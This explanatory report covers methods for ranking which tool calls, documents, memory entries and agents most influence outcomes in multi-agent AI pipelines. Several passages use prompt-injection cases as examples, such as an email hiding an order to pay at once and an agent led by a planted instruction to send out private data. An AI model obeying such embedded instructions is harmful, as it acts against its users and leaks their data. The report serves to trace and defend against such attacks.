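# Finding the tool calls and data sources that most shape multi-agent outcomes

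## What influence means in a pipeline of AI agents

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents work on one task and pass results to one another. One run can contain dozens of messages, searches, documents and database look-ups, but usually only a few of them change how the run ends. Influence ranking is a family of methods for finding those few. An analyst removes or alters one part of a run at a time, measures how much the outcome changes, and sorts the parts by the size of the effect. Developers can use the ranking to decide where to start investigating a failure. They can also use it before anything fails, to find sources that affect so many decisions that a mistake in them, or an attacker with access to them, could do serious damage.

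Operators of networks and web services have long relied on anomaly detection, which flags steps or runs that look unusual, regardless of their effect. Anyone considering influence ranking therefore needs to know whether it catches harms that anomaly detection misses, and how much computation it requires.

### Agents, tools and traces

An agent is a large language model with standing instructions (the system prompt) and a set of tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. At each step the model chooses whether to call a tool, hand work to another agent or give an answer. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, worked with two typical examples. Their stock market assistant has three agents and nine tools. One agent is an orchestrator, which assigns work to the other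 two, one for market data and one for searches. Their research and writing assistant has nine agents and six tools, with one orchestrator in charge of two others.

Commercial products have the same structure. In the multi-agent service that OpenAI documents, a main agent delegates to subagents, by default up to six at a time, and combines what they return. Each subagent has its own context, which is the text a model is given to produce its next output. When the task involves files, all the agents share one filesystem, so one agent can affect another by changing a file, without sending it a message. An agent can similarly affect agents in later runs through memory entries that persist between runs. In this report, "component" means any part that a method can rank: an agent, a tool, a single tool call, a document, a memory entry or a message.

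After a run, an analyst works from the trace, which is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls, tool results, memory reads and writes, and final outcome. Some traces contain much more detail than others. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared logging standard still in development, defines records for agent calls, tool executions and retrievals. It recommends including token counts (tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write) but makes message text optional. A trace that follows this standard may therefore show that an agent consulted a customer record but omit the record's contents. OpenAI's live event stream can also omit message text, although developers can look up each subagent's saved history later.

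Even a full trace can mislead, because a logged result may no longer have been in the context when the model made its decision. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and assembles its context, that deleted a third of all tool results while the context window was 93% empty. It deleted results based on their position, regardless of their value.

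Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a log can record that a subagent produced a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without it. Provenance graphs, which link each output to the inputs that fed it, narrow down the candidates, and centrality scores rank components by their position in the network. Neither shows whether a component changed the outcome, which can only be tested by altering something and observing the result.

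### Influence as the effect of an intervention

Influence is how much the outcome, or its probability, changes when an analyst removes a component, replaces it or resamples it from the same model. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failed run if replacing that step and re-running everything after it changes the final result. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) score how well a run went and define an event's contribution as the score of the actual run minus the score of the run with a neutral substitute in the event's place.

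The choice of substitute can change an influence score more than is obvious from the formula. To measure a database's influence, an analyst can remove the tool, make it return an empty result, or make it return a different customer's record. An agent may stop and ask a human if the database is missing, but carry on if it gets the wrong record. An influence score therefore means little unless its user knows which substitute was used.

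Researchers mostly measure influence in one of two ways. One is the change in the probability of an outcome: run the pipeline many times with the component and many times without it, and compare how often the outcome occurs. The other looks at a single decision. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next output, so an analyst can take the action that the agent chose and ask how probable it would have been with one piece of the context missing. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, a defence against hijacked agents, define the influence of a piece X as

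log P(action | context) − log P(action | context without X)

When an action's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.02, the natural logarithm of that probability drops by about 3.7, because the action has become 40 times less likely and the logarithm of 40 is about 3.7. The measure depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.008 to 0.0002 gives the same 3.7, although the action was improbable all along. The measure works well for identifying which source lies behind an action that happened, but it is a poor guide to how often a source matters across many runs.

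The log-probability drop predates agents. *ContextCite* (2024) used it to compare methods for tracing a model's answer to passages in its prompt. Deleting the passages that a method ranks highest should make the original answer less likely, and a larger drop indicates a better method.

The simplest way to rank components is leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time and keeps the rest. For a context with N sources, this takes N + 1 passes through the model, one with everything present and one for each removal (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024, *AttriBoT*). If two sources contain the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both score near zero even when the outcome depends on that fact. Shapley values address this by averaging a component's contribution over all groups of the others, but they require more computation.

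A source can also score low because the model learned the content in training and didn't need the source. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) therefore treats passages with a below-average share of the total effect as mostly covered by the model's own knowledge.

The more serious problem for pipelines is that deleting a document at the moment of decision does not delete what agents wrote after reading it. Kim and colleagues found that removing a malicious instruction from the context was often not enough, because the agent's earlier reasoning already reflected it and could lead to the same action again. Their defence therefore blanks out that reasoning too. In the extreme case, an orchestrator sees only a subagent's summary. The raw document is never in its context, so a measurement there would put the document's influence at zero. To measure the document's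 full effect, an analyst has to go back to the step where it entered and let the run continue from there.

### An invented example: approving an invoice

Suppose a company uses a pipeline to approve invoices. One agent looks up the supplier in the vendor database, another searches the news for reports about the supplier, and a third reads the email that came with the invoice. An orchestrator then approves or refuses payment. The company, the pipeline and all the numbers here are invented. With every source in place, the pipeline approves a certain invoice with probability 0.90. Removing the sources one at a time gives this:

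| Source removed | Probability of approval | Fall in probability | Log-probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor database | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Email | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| News search | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The vendor database ranks first by a wide margin, followed by the email and then the news search. Both measures always give the same order when every comparison starts from the same value, here 0.90, but they can disagree when an analyst compares sources across different decisions.

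Suppose the news search returned a garbled page, with half of it in another language and one paragraph repeated thirty times. The vendor record looks normal, with the right fields and a well-formed bank account number, but the account belongs to somebody other than the supplier. An anomaly detector trained on normal runs will flag the news page, which moved the decision by two percentage points, and miss the vendor record, which caused the payment to go to the wrong account. The influence ranking puts the vendor record first, so a clerk with time to check one source would check that one, and would find the error if the company has the supplier's correct account number somewhere else.

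How odd a component looks and how much it influences the outcome are separate properties, and they can combine in four ways:

| | Looks normal | Looks odd |
|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | The wrong vendor record. The detector passes it and the ranking puts it first. | An email with a hidden order to pay at once, which the agent follows. Both methods pick it out. |
| **Low influence** | A routine covering email. Both methods leave it alone. | The garbled news page. The detector flags it and the ranking puts it last. |

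Influence ranking has something to add in the upper left cell. Early evidence is mixed on how often real failures fall there. The failures that Pathak and colleagues' detectors missed closely resembled normal runs, and in *MAADBench* (2026) detectors tended to miss the step that began a chain of failures and catch the steps downstream of it. But *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) includes cases where the anomaly scores were highest at the steps that introduced the errors.

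High influence isn't in itself a sign of harm. The vendor database should be the main influence on the decision to pay a vendor, and a correct record could have had the same influence of 0.60. It would be more worrying if the pipeline's approvals hardly changed without the database. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary runs, where the user's request rightly had the most influence over sensitive actions such as sending a message or writing a file.

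Wang and colleagues note that a tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false memory entry can cause an action without supporting it. A ranking by influence therefore produces only a shortlist. An influence score doesn't measure whether a source is accurate or whether it should have that much influence, so a person or another check still has to judge both for each source near the top.

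### Why one run is not enough, and how to count the cost

Nobody can determine the 0.90 probability in the invoice example from a single run. Language models usually pick their words at random, in proportion to the probabilities they assign, so the same input can produce different runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also attributes variation to the behaviour of outside services that the agent calls and to the method of scoring the result.

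Setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which in theory makes it choose the most likely token every time, does not remove this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a set of 500 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between repeats of the same configuration, and the variation persisted at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They went on to search different parts of the code, and only one solved the task. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes the variation at temperature zero to how hosted services round numbers and batch requests together, and observes that a local model handling one request at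 a time, with a fixed random seed, replays exactly.

If a single re-run of the invoice task without the vendor database ends in a refusal, that shows very little, since one run in ten ends that way even with the database. Shah's answer is to repeat each intervention many times and report the effect with a confidence interval. Smaller effects need more runs. Detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.30 would need about a dozen runs with the vendor database and as many without it, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The email's effect would need almost 700 runs on each side, and the news search's over 3,800.

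Bjarnason and colleagues' calculations show the same pattern. At the typical variability they saw, one run of the whole benchmark per agent is enough to detect a 10-point improvement, while detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Finding the top of an influence ranking therefore takes fairly few runs, but putting the bottom in order takes very many. Few people need the bottom of the ranking. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel note that in tasks such as summarising and question answering, usually only a small number of sources significantly influence the response.

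Published costs come in several units, and they don't convert neatly into one another:

- **Model calls.** The log-probability drop needs one pass through the model per removal. For the invoice's three sources that makes four passes, provided all three sources are in the orchestrator's context.
- **Re-executed runs.** Measuring the change in an outcome means running the pipeline again, with all the model and tool calls that involves. A dozen repeats in each of the invoice's four conditions makes 48 runs.
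- **Tokens.** These largely determine the bill, and a count of runs predicts them badly. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that runs of the same coding task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. Most of the cost was input, because the whole history goes back into the model at every round. Restarting from a late step saves the earlier steps but still pays for reading them.
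- **Added delay.** This matters when the check has to finish before the agent acts. Kim and colleagues keep it short by sending all the shortened contexts to a smaller model in one batch. The smaller model also gets round another obstacle, since some commercial interfaces do not support the measurement.

Liu and Li list risk separately from resources and money because an action that uses few tokens can still delete data or write something wrong. Replaying a pipeline carries the same risk. If the invoice pipeline were connected to a real bank, 48 re-runs would pay the supplier about 35 times, so the payment tool has to be replaced with a mock before the re-runs start.

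## Tracing an action back to its sources with provenance records

Re-running a pipeline once for every component takes a lot of compute, so it helps to first rule out the components that could not have influenced the decision. A provenance graph makes this possible by linking each output back to its inputs, and software can build the graph while the pipeline runs.

Scientists kept provenance records for computer workflows long before AI agents, often in PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. PROV has three kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is the person or program responsible for an activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to AI agents and applies it to a 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

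### Recording a metal print layer by layer

The printer builds a metal part in layers, and sensors take readings at each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer uses the readings to predict how different control settings would affect the coming layers, and an evaluation program scores the options. An AI agent running on GPT-4o then picks one. The agent also sees its earlier decisions, so a single mistake can affect many later layers.

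For every layer, the system records five activities and the data that each used and produced:

| Activity | Data it used | Data it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor driver | Experiment setup | Sensor readings |
| Physics model | Sensor readings | Control options |
| Evaluation | Control options | Scores |
| Call to GPT-4o | Prompt | Response |
| Agent's decision tool | Scores, control options, decision for the previous layer | Decision |

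The graph also links the decision tool to the model call that informed it, and the response and the decision to the agent. Developers need to change little code to record this. They add one line above each tool function to save its inputs and outputs, and a wrapper around the model to save each prompt and response with the model's name and settings. Flowcept, an open-source program, collects these records in one database.

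Suppose an engineer notices an odd decision at layer 2. A query can trace it back to the tool run that produced it, and then to the model call, with its prompt and response. If the prompt contained correct scores and the response misread them, the mistake began with the model. If the scores were already wrong, the engineer can trace them back through the evaluation and the physics model to the sensor readings. Following the links forwards from the bad decision shows all the later decisions it fed into, and therefore which layers need inspection.

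Souza and colleagues showed five queries of this kind on an imitation of the planned workflow, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not ready. Engineers can also type such questions in plain English into a chat window. The evaluation is only a demonstration, with no figures for how often a query leads to the true cause or how much time and storage the recording adds. Each query starts from a decision that somebody already suspects, so the graph can help explain a harm only after a person or another method has noticed it.

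### Why the graph doesn't rank its candidates

A decision's ancestors are all the nodes that lead to it through a chain of links. In the printing workflow, a print can have thousands of layers. Each layer adds 11 nodes (the five activities and six pieces of data), and each decision uses the previous one. The decision at layer 1,000 therefore has 11,000 ancestors, including the sensor readings from layer 1.

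An agent that keeps one long history has the same problem after a few steps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a system for deleting information from a chatbot's memory. The system links every message in the model's context to the model's reply. This rule is sensible for deletion, since a missing link could leave a trace of the deleted text behind, but an analyst looking for a cause is left with every earlier item still in the context as an ancestor of the reply.

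*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) uses narrower rules for provenance links. It links two events if one wrote a stored value that the other read, if an identifier from a tool result reappears in a later tool call, if they are a call and its result, or if they are calls from the same message.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that a single agent handles the whole invoice from the earlier example, makes its calls one at a time and keeps everything in its context. Its last action is a call that pays the account number in the vendor record. These are the ancestors of that payment:

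| Earlier item | If everything in context counts | If only the narrower links count |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pay the invoice | Yes | No |
| Call to the vendor database | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor record, with the account number | Yes | Yes |
| Call to the news search | Yes | No |
| News page | Yes | No |
| Call to open the email | Yes | No |
| Email | Yes | No |

The first rule gives seven unranked candidates. The second leaves only the vendor record and the call that fetched it, which is a good answer if the account number was the problem. But if the email contained a hidden instruction to pay at once, the agent could obey it without copying any identifier from the email, and the second rule's graph would leave out the real cause.

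Wang and colleagues survey 71 works on provenance records and separate the items that a step used, which an ordinary log shows, from those it depended on, which usually only a test such as replay or removal can show. They note that "a step may consume ten artifacts and depend on one". More detailed logs only list more inputs, without showing which ones the step depended on. Wang and colleagues therefore advise teams that must audit an agent to log at the step level and spend the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on having people label which evidence supports which claim. They consider the agent's own account of its sources the weakest kind of link, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions.

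### Scoring the history one component at a time

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an action that needs explaining although nothing failed. A customer asks about a delayed shipment, and the agent immediately issues a refund. No tool reports an error and the customer is happy, so a method that looks for failures would find none. The paper's method traced the refund to a memory entry about earlier refunds that had earned high ratings.

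The method has two stages. In the first, the analyst feeds the recorded history to the model one component at a time. After each addition, the model gives the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The score of component number i is

log P(action | components 1 to i) − log P(action | components 1 to i − 1)

Suppose an agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction, reasons that it should obey, and sends out private data. In this invented example, the model gives the sending action a probability of 0.001 when the context contains only the user's request. Adding the email raises the probability to 0.30, and adding the agent's reasoning raises it to 0.90. Each source's score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it raises the probability, so the email scores 5.7 (ln 300) and the reasoning scores 1.1 (ln 3). Leave-one-out could easily miss the email's influence,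 because the agent's reasoning would still reflect the email after it was removed.

A weakness of scoring in order is that if two documents contain the same fact, the first gets nearly all the credit and the second almost none, although either would have been enough. An early instruction that matters only in combination with a later result also scores low, and the later result gets the credit for both.

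The second stage looks for the important sentences inside the components that scored highest. It adds two measures. One is the familiar log-probability drop when a sentence is missing. The other is how well the action's probability holds up when the sentence is all that the model sees. The full history appears in both measures with opposite signs and cancels out, which leaves

log P(action | the sentence alone) − log P(action | the history up to that component, without the sentence)

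A sentence scores high if the action is likely given that sentence alone and unlikely when the sentence is removed. Both stages are interventions in which the analyst changes what the model sees and measures the effect on a single action. Neither stage lets the agent continue from the altered history, so they don't measure the effect on the rest of the run.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of agents built on Llama-3.1-70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user described buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice. In its top sentence, the user said the laptop had helped them earn $800. Five people marked the sentences they thought had led to each action, and a sentence counted as correct only if all five had marked it. The method's top sentence was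 correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's effect from many random removals.

Those percentages match 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16, so the advantage seems to be only two answers. People also decided which answers were correct by reading the runs, and they can overlook a sentence that affected the model but doesn't look important. Qian and colleagues report no timings, but the formulas imply one pass through the model per component and two per sentence. A history of 20 components would take 20 passes, and a component of 30 sentences would take another 60.

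### What happens when the cause lies further back

Eight runs are too few to show how well the first stage works in general. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 1,351 runs they collected, some with as many as 97 components. Each run ends in an ordinary task action, an unsafe action or a refusal, and is labelled with the one component that was the main cause. Language models helped to write the labels, and people reviewed them.

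Overall, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of runs, and scoring the components in order did so in 37%. The average hides a large difference between near and distant causes. Pooling the results for the three kinds of ending gives these success rates:

| Method | Cause directly before the action (511 runs) | Cause further back (838 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 92% | 30% |
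| Scoring in order | 45% | 32% |

In 117 of the 511 easier runs, only the system prompt and the user's request came before the action, so both methods were bound to do well on those. Leave-one-out's lead disappears when at least one other component separates the cause from the action. A likely reason is that the components in between repeat or build on the cause.

The better method also depends on the kind of action. For ordinary task actions, scoring in order found the cause in 62% of runs and leave-one-out found it in 37%. For refusals, scoring in order found it in 15% and leave-one-out in 70%. Analysts therefore can't assume that a method tested on one kind of action will work on another.

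For some of the unsafe runs, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps that spread an attacker's influence and the steps that carried out the harmful action. Leave-one-out placed 64% to 90% of the harmful-action steps among its top three components, depending on the source of the runs, but only 21% to 29% of the steps that spread the influence. A developer who relied on it would usually see how the harm was carried out but often miss how the attacker's influence led to it.

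### One action can have several sources

Chen and colleagues give each action one main cause. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, argue that the right answer depends on what the auditor wants to know. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the customer's first message supplied the booking number. A method that returns only the top component can explain why the agent cancelled or where the booking number came from, but not both.

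A3Bench pairs each action with a question. Its 1,396 questions cover runs from two existing collections: tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and AgentDojo, which exposes agents to instructions hidden in the content they read. The questions ask which policy an action was based on, where a value in a tool call came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. Each correct answer names one source step and any later steps that carried the information to the action. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the source labels that both examined.

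Liu and colleagues also propose a method that never runs the agent's own model, which is useful when that model is available only through a company's interface. A small open model reads the run instead:

1. The software uses the question to write an alternative to the real action. If the question is about a booking number, the alternative goes ahead without committing to that number.
2. The small model sees both versions as options A and B, once in each order, and the software measures how strongly it prefers the real action.
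3. One backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how much a tiny change in each token would alter that preference.
4. The software increases the weight of tokens that resemble the question. It then adds up the weights within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps do not win just because of their length.

As a formula, a step with n tokens scores

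(1/√n) × sum over its tokens of sensitivity × exp(similarity to the question / τ)

where τ is a setting that controls how much the similarity counts. The score is partly a measure of sensitivity and partly one of textual similarity. Nothing is removed from the context, and the sensitivity belongs to a different model from the one that acted. Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history of an action and does not establish causes inside the acting model.

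The approach needs two forward passes and one backward pass per question, compared with about 41 passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. On one GPU it took 2 to 3 seconds, while the methods that repeatedly alter the input took 6 to 16. Accuracy depended on which small model was used. With IBM's Granite, the method ranked the correct source first for 57% of 1,041 test questions, compared with 38% for ContextCite and 32% for leave-one-out. With a small Qwen model, it did so for 38%, while leave-one-out reached 45%. The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage because they cannot take the question into account.

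The best method combined three small models and, when they disagreed, used another language model to choose among their top candidates. It found the right source for 64.5% of questions, taking 7.4 seconds per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole run and the question, found the right source for 60.4% and took 14 seconds, but was slightly better at identifying the steps in between.

Liu and colleagues also checked that the question made a difference by keeping the run and the action fixed and swapping in a question about something else. When the question no longer matched the source, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.67 to 0.36. This measure averages scores of 1 when the right source comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on.

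The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because, on runs by open models, some of the small models found the labelled sources better than the acting model's own gradients did. If the labels marked what had influenced the acting model's action, its own gradients should have had an advantage. A3Bench probably measures how well a method finds the source that an auditor would accept. This is useful for an audit, but that source may differ from the component whose removal would have changed the action.

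### Matching sentences by their meaning

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) matches each sentence an agent writes to a source without rerunning any language model. The software runs beside the agent and compares each sentence with the text the agent had read, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It finds the passage in each input document that is closest in meaning to the sentence, then labels the closest of these passages as the source.

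The software also uses the similarity as a confidence score and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In one example, it attributed a sentence 66% to a tool result and 34% to the model. Tracing the model's share back to its training data takes other methods. The software computes the similarity scores without any intervention, so they measure only how closely a sentence resembles a source. The agent might have written the same sentence without that source.

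On ten web-search tasks in Chinese, the software named the correct type of source (the user's prompt, the web or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model that wrote the answers. In longer sessions made by joining those tasks, accuracy was 55% to 63%. The software often made mistakes because answers tend to repeat words from the user's question. In seven of ten test sessions, it ranked the question above the web page that the agent was actually using. Its confidence scores also didn't reliably indicate which source was right, differing from the real accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average.

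The system can run on ordinary processors, as Hou and colleagues want, but slowly. On a graphics processor, it took about one second per turn in the longer sessions and 12 to 15 seconds on the ten separate tasks. On an ordinary processor in a live installation, the median time was 8.7 seconds, and a job with 70 sentences and 41 documents took 168 seconds. The matching happens in the background, so the agent does not have to wait, but the result may come too late to stop an action.

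A source can affect a decision without leaving similar words in it, which is a bigger problem for influence ranking than speed. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) gives an example from agent memory: a commitment to a meeting time may depend on a travel plan that shares no vocabulary with it, while two notes about the same meeting may have nothing to do with each other. The paper's system uses similarity and recorded links only to find candidates, then tests each one counterfactually.

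### Finding the faulty step in an agent's memory

Memory makes tracing harder because the cause of a failure may lie in an earlier session. An agent might store a user's preference correctly, overwrite it by mistake a week later, and give a wrong answer a month after that. Wang and colleagues found that all the memory systems they reviewed record at least some information about what the agent stores and retrieves, but none fully handles conflicting entries or checks entries against evidence.

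In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built provenance graphs for four memory systems by adding recording code to each. Each node is either an operation, such as extracting a fact from a message or updating an entry, or a piece of data passed between operations. People then examined 160 failures and, in each, marked the earliest operation whose correction would have led to the right answer if every later operation also worked properly.

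Deng and colleagues did not check this by replay, because re-running all the later operations would have taken too much computation and a later operation might have failed even after the correction. Their automatic method, MemTrace, relies on a language model's judgement instead. The model starts from the user's question and the messages most likely to contain the answer, then follows the links forwards, inspecting one operation at a time until it finds the fault. The method chooses those messages using the correct answer, which a developer has during testing but rarely in live use.

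They compared it with two alternatives. One gives the model the whole log at once, and drops many early operations because the log is too long. The other, MemTrace-OBS, removes the links and lets the model search the log for keywords. With GPT-5.4, the results per failure were:

| Method | Faulty operation found | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 19% | 1.17 million | 0.9 |
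| Following the graph | 38% | 1.88 million | 4.1 |
| Searching the log | 46% | 0.30 million | 1.0 |

Searching the log was more accurate overall than following the graph and used about a sixth of the tokens. Following the graph worked better on systems where mistakes often began early, when the system first stored or updated a fact. On Mem0, one such memory system, it found 59% of the faulty operations, compared with 55% for searching the log. Searching the log was much more accurate where most mistakes happened during retrieval or in the final answer. On a system that simply retrieves stored passages, it found 88% of the faulty operations, compared with 66% for following the graph. With GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, following the graph was more accurate overall but found only 14% of the faulty operations.

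The graph itself can also contain mistakes. *PACMI* (2026) uses such a graph to find memory entries that are no longer valid after a fact changes, but people supplied the links by hand. The paper says the main experiment it lacks is a test of how performance falls when the links come from a language model or contain errors.

Deng and colleagues tested whether MemTrace's findings could guide repairs. They used MemTrace to locate faulty operations in Mem0, then had an automatic optimiser rewrite only the prompts involved in those operations. After three rounds, Mem0's score on a set of questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Without this guidance, the optimiser lowered the score to 44.7%. So a method that misses most of the faults can still direct repairs to places where a change improves the outcome.

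## Replacing agents' outputs in 30 workflows, compared with network centrality

Scoring a recorded history shows which earlier items made an action likely, but not what the other agents would have done if one of those items had been different. An analyst can find out by replacing one agent's output and letting the rest of the workflow continue. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025), a method from Fujitsu Research of Europe, does this for each agent and ranks the agents by how much the result changes.

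In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) had already measured an agent's importance by how much the reward changed when its actions were randomised. Giloni and colleagues present CAIR as the first method to measure each agent's influence in a workflow of language models. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier methods, including one from 2023 that passes agents' ratings of each other through their communication network.

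### How CAIR scores an agent

A developer first supplies representative queries, one for each function of the workflow. For each query, CAIR works through four steps offline, before the workflow handles live requests:

1. It runs the workflow normally and records the input and output of every activation. An activation is one turn by one agent, so an agent that acts three times has three.
2. It asks a language model to rewrite one activation's output so that it differs as much as possible from the original but is still a valid response to the same input.
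3. It lets the later agents continue from the rewritten output, and records the new final output and the order in which the agents acted.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other activation.

The rewritten output keeps the original's format and style, so it resembles the wrong but normal-looking vendor record in the invoice example. CAIR therefore estimates how far such an error would spread. Giloni and colleagues did not run an anomaly detector on the rewritten outputs, so their results don't show how many of these errors one would miss.

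To compare two texts, CAIR turns each into an embedding and takes the cosine distance between them, which is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It does this once for the two final outputs (the final change) and once for the agent's original and rewritten outputs (the replacement change). A drastic rewrite would tend to change the final output more than a mild one, so CAIR subtracts part of the replacement change:

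output change = final change − factor × replacement change

The factor is the number of activations from the replaced one onward, divided by the number in the whole run. Suppose a run has four activations and CAIR replaces the second. Three of the four count, so the factor is 3/4, or 0.75. If the final change is 0.6 and the replacement change is 0.4, the output change is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

A rewritten output can also lead the workflow to call different agents. CAIR measures this with the edit distance, the number of agents one would have to add, remove or swap to turn the old order into the new one. The influence score combines the two measures:

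influence = α × output change + β × edit distance

Giloni and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.4, and recommend a larger β for workflows whose agents can more freely choose which agent acts next. In the example, the score is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 if the order of agents stays the same. It would rise to 0.58 if the rewrite also made the workflow skip one agent. If an agent has several activations, its score is the highest among them.

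Embeddings are a crude way to detect harm, because two long payment approvals that differ only in the account number may have almost the same embedding. Giloni and colleagues checked the embeddings on five pairs of structured records, too few to show how often embeddings miss a small but costly change. In the invoice pipeline, a developer would do better to compare the account numbers directly.

### Looking up a ranking for a new query

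The offline analysis is too slow to repeat for every request, so CAIR stores the rankings. When a new query arrives, CAIR finds the most similar stored query and uses its ranking. This takes one embedding and a few comparisons, much less computation than a single call to a language model. In Giloni and colleagues' example, a gift-suggestion workflow, ten new queries each matched a stored query for the right function.

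CAIR looks up the ranking before the workflow starts, so the ranking can't reflect anything that happens during the run. If an attacker changed a supplier's account number overnight, the invoice pipeline would get the same ranking as the day before. The ranking can still help a developer decide where to put a check, but the check itself has to detect the changed account number.

### Two measures of network centrality

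Centrality scores are an alternative that requires no model calls, only a map of which agents communicate. Giloni and colleagues compared CAIR with two of these scores.

Betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. In the invoice pipeline, the orchestrator communicates with three agents, which don't communicate with each other. Those three form three pairs, and the shortest path between each pair goes through the orchestrator. Its betweenness is therefore 3/3 = 1, and the others score 0.

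Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if its neighbours have high scores. Each agent's score, multiplied by a constant λ that is the same for the whole network, must equal the sum of its neighbours' scores. If the three outer agents score 1 each, the orchestrator's score and λ are both √3, or about 1.73. The scores of the orchestrator's neighbours add up to 3, which is √3 × √3, and each outer agent's only neighbour, the orchestrator, scores √3, which is √3 × 1.

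The last column of this table repeats the invented results from removing each source:

| Agent | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Fall in approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 1.73 | Not measured |
| Vendor database agent | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Email agent | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| News agent | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

Both centrality measures rank the orchestrator first and give the other three the same score because those three occupy the same position in the network. However, the vendor database has 30 times the effect of the news search.

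### Results for chains, orchestrators and routers

For the comparison, Giloni and colleagues built AAW-Zoo, a collection of 30 small workflows for jobs such as suggesting gifts, planning trips and writing cover letters. It contains ten workflows of each of these designs:

- **Chains** have five or six agents, each of which passes its output to the next.
- **Orchestrator workflows** have six or seven agents, including the orchestrator.
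- **Router workflows** have eight to eleven agents. A router reads the query and picks one of three fixed branches, then plays no further part. A shared output agent finishes the job.

Nobody knows the true influence of each agent in these workflows, so the researchers built a reference ranking. They ran 150 queries for each function and turned the difference between each agent's input and output into numbers. They then trained a small statistical model to predict the embedding of the final output from those numbers, and used SHAP, a tool that estimates Shapley values, to score how much each agent's numbers affected the model's predictions.

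This table shows how often each method's top agent matched the reference's top agent:

| Design | Random choice | Betweenness | Eigenvector | CAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 19.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 35.0% |
| Orchestrator | 16.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Router | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Overall | 15.9% | 43.0% | 49.3% | 76.1% |

CAIR's overall lead comes entirely from the router workflows. Without them, eigenvector centrality would average 74% and CAIR 67.5%. Giloni and colleagues say centrality fails on router workflows because it relies on a fixed network, while which agents run depends on the query. The router's position may also have lowered its centrality score. No agent comes before the router, so if the graph's links run only one way, no path passes through it and its betweenness is zero.

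CAIR has a built-in advantage in these workflows. When it replaces a router's output, it prompts the language model to name a different branch, which changes the order of agents. The prompt forbids such a switch for any other agent. Switching between two branches of two agents each gives an edit distance of 2, which adds 0.8 to the router's score if the formula is applied as written. CAIR will therefore almost always rank the router first, which a developer could have guessed without running anything.

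The comparison of the top two agents, in either order, is more informative:

| Design | Betweenness | Eigenvector | CAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42.0% | 57.0% | 84.0% |
| Orchestrator | 0% | 0% | 65.5% |
| Router | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |

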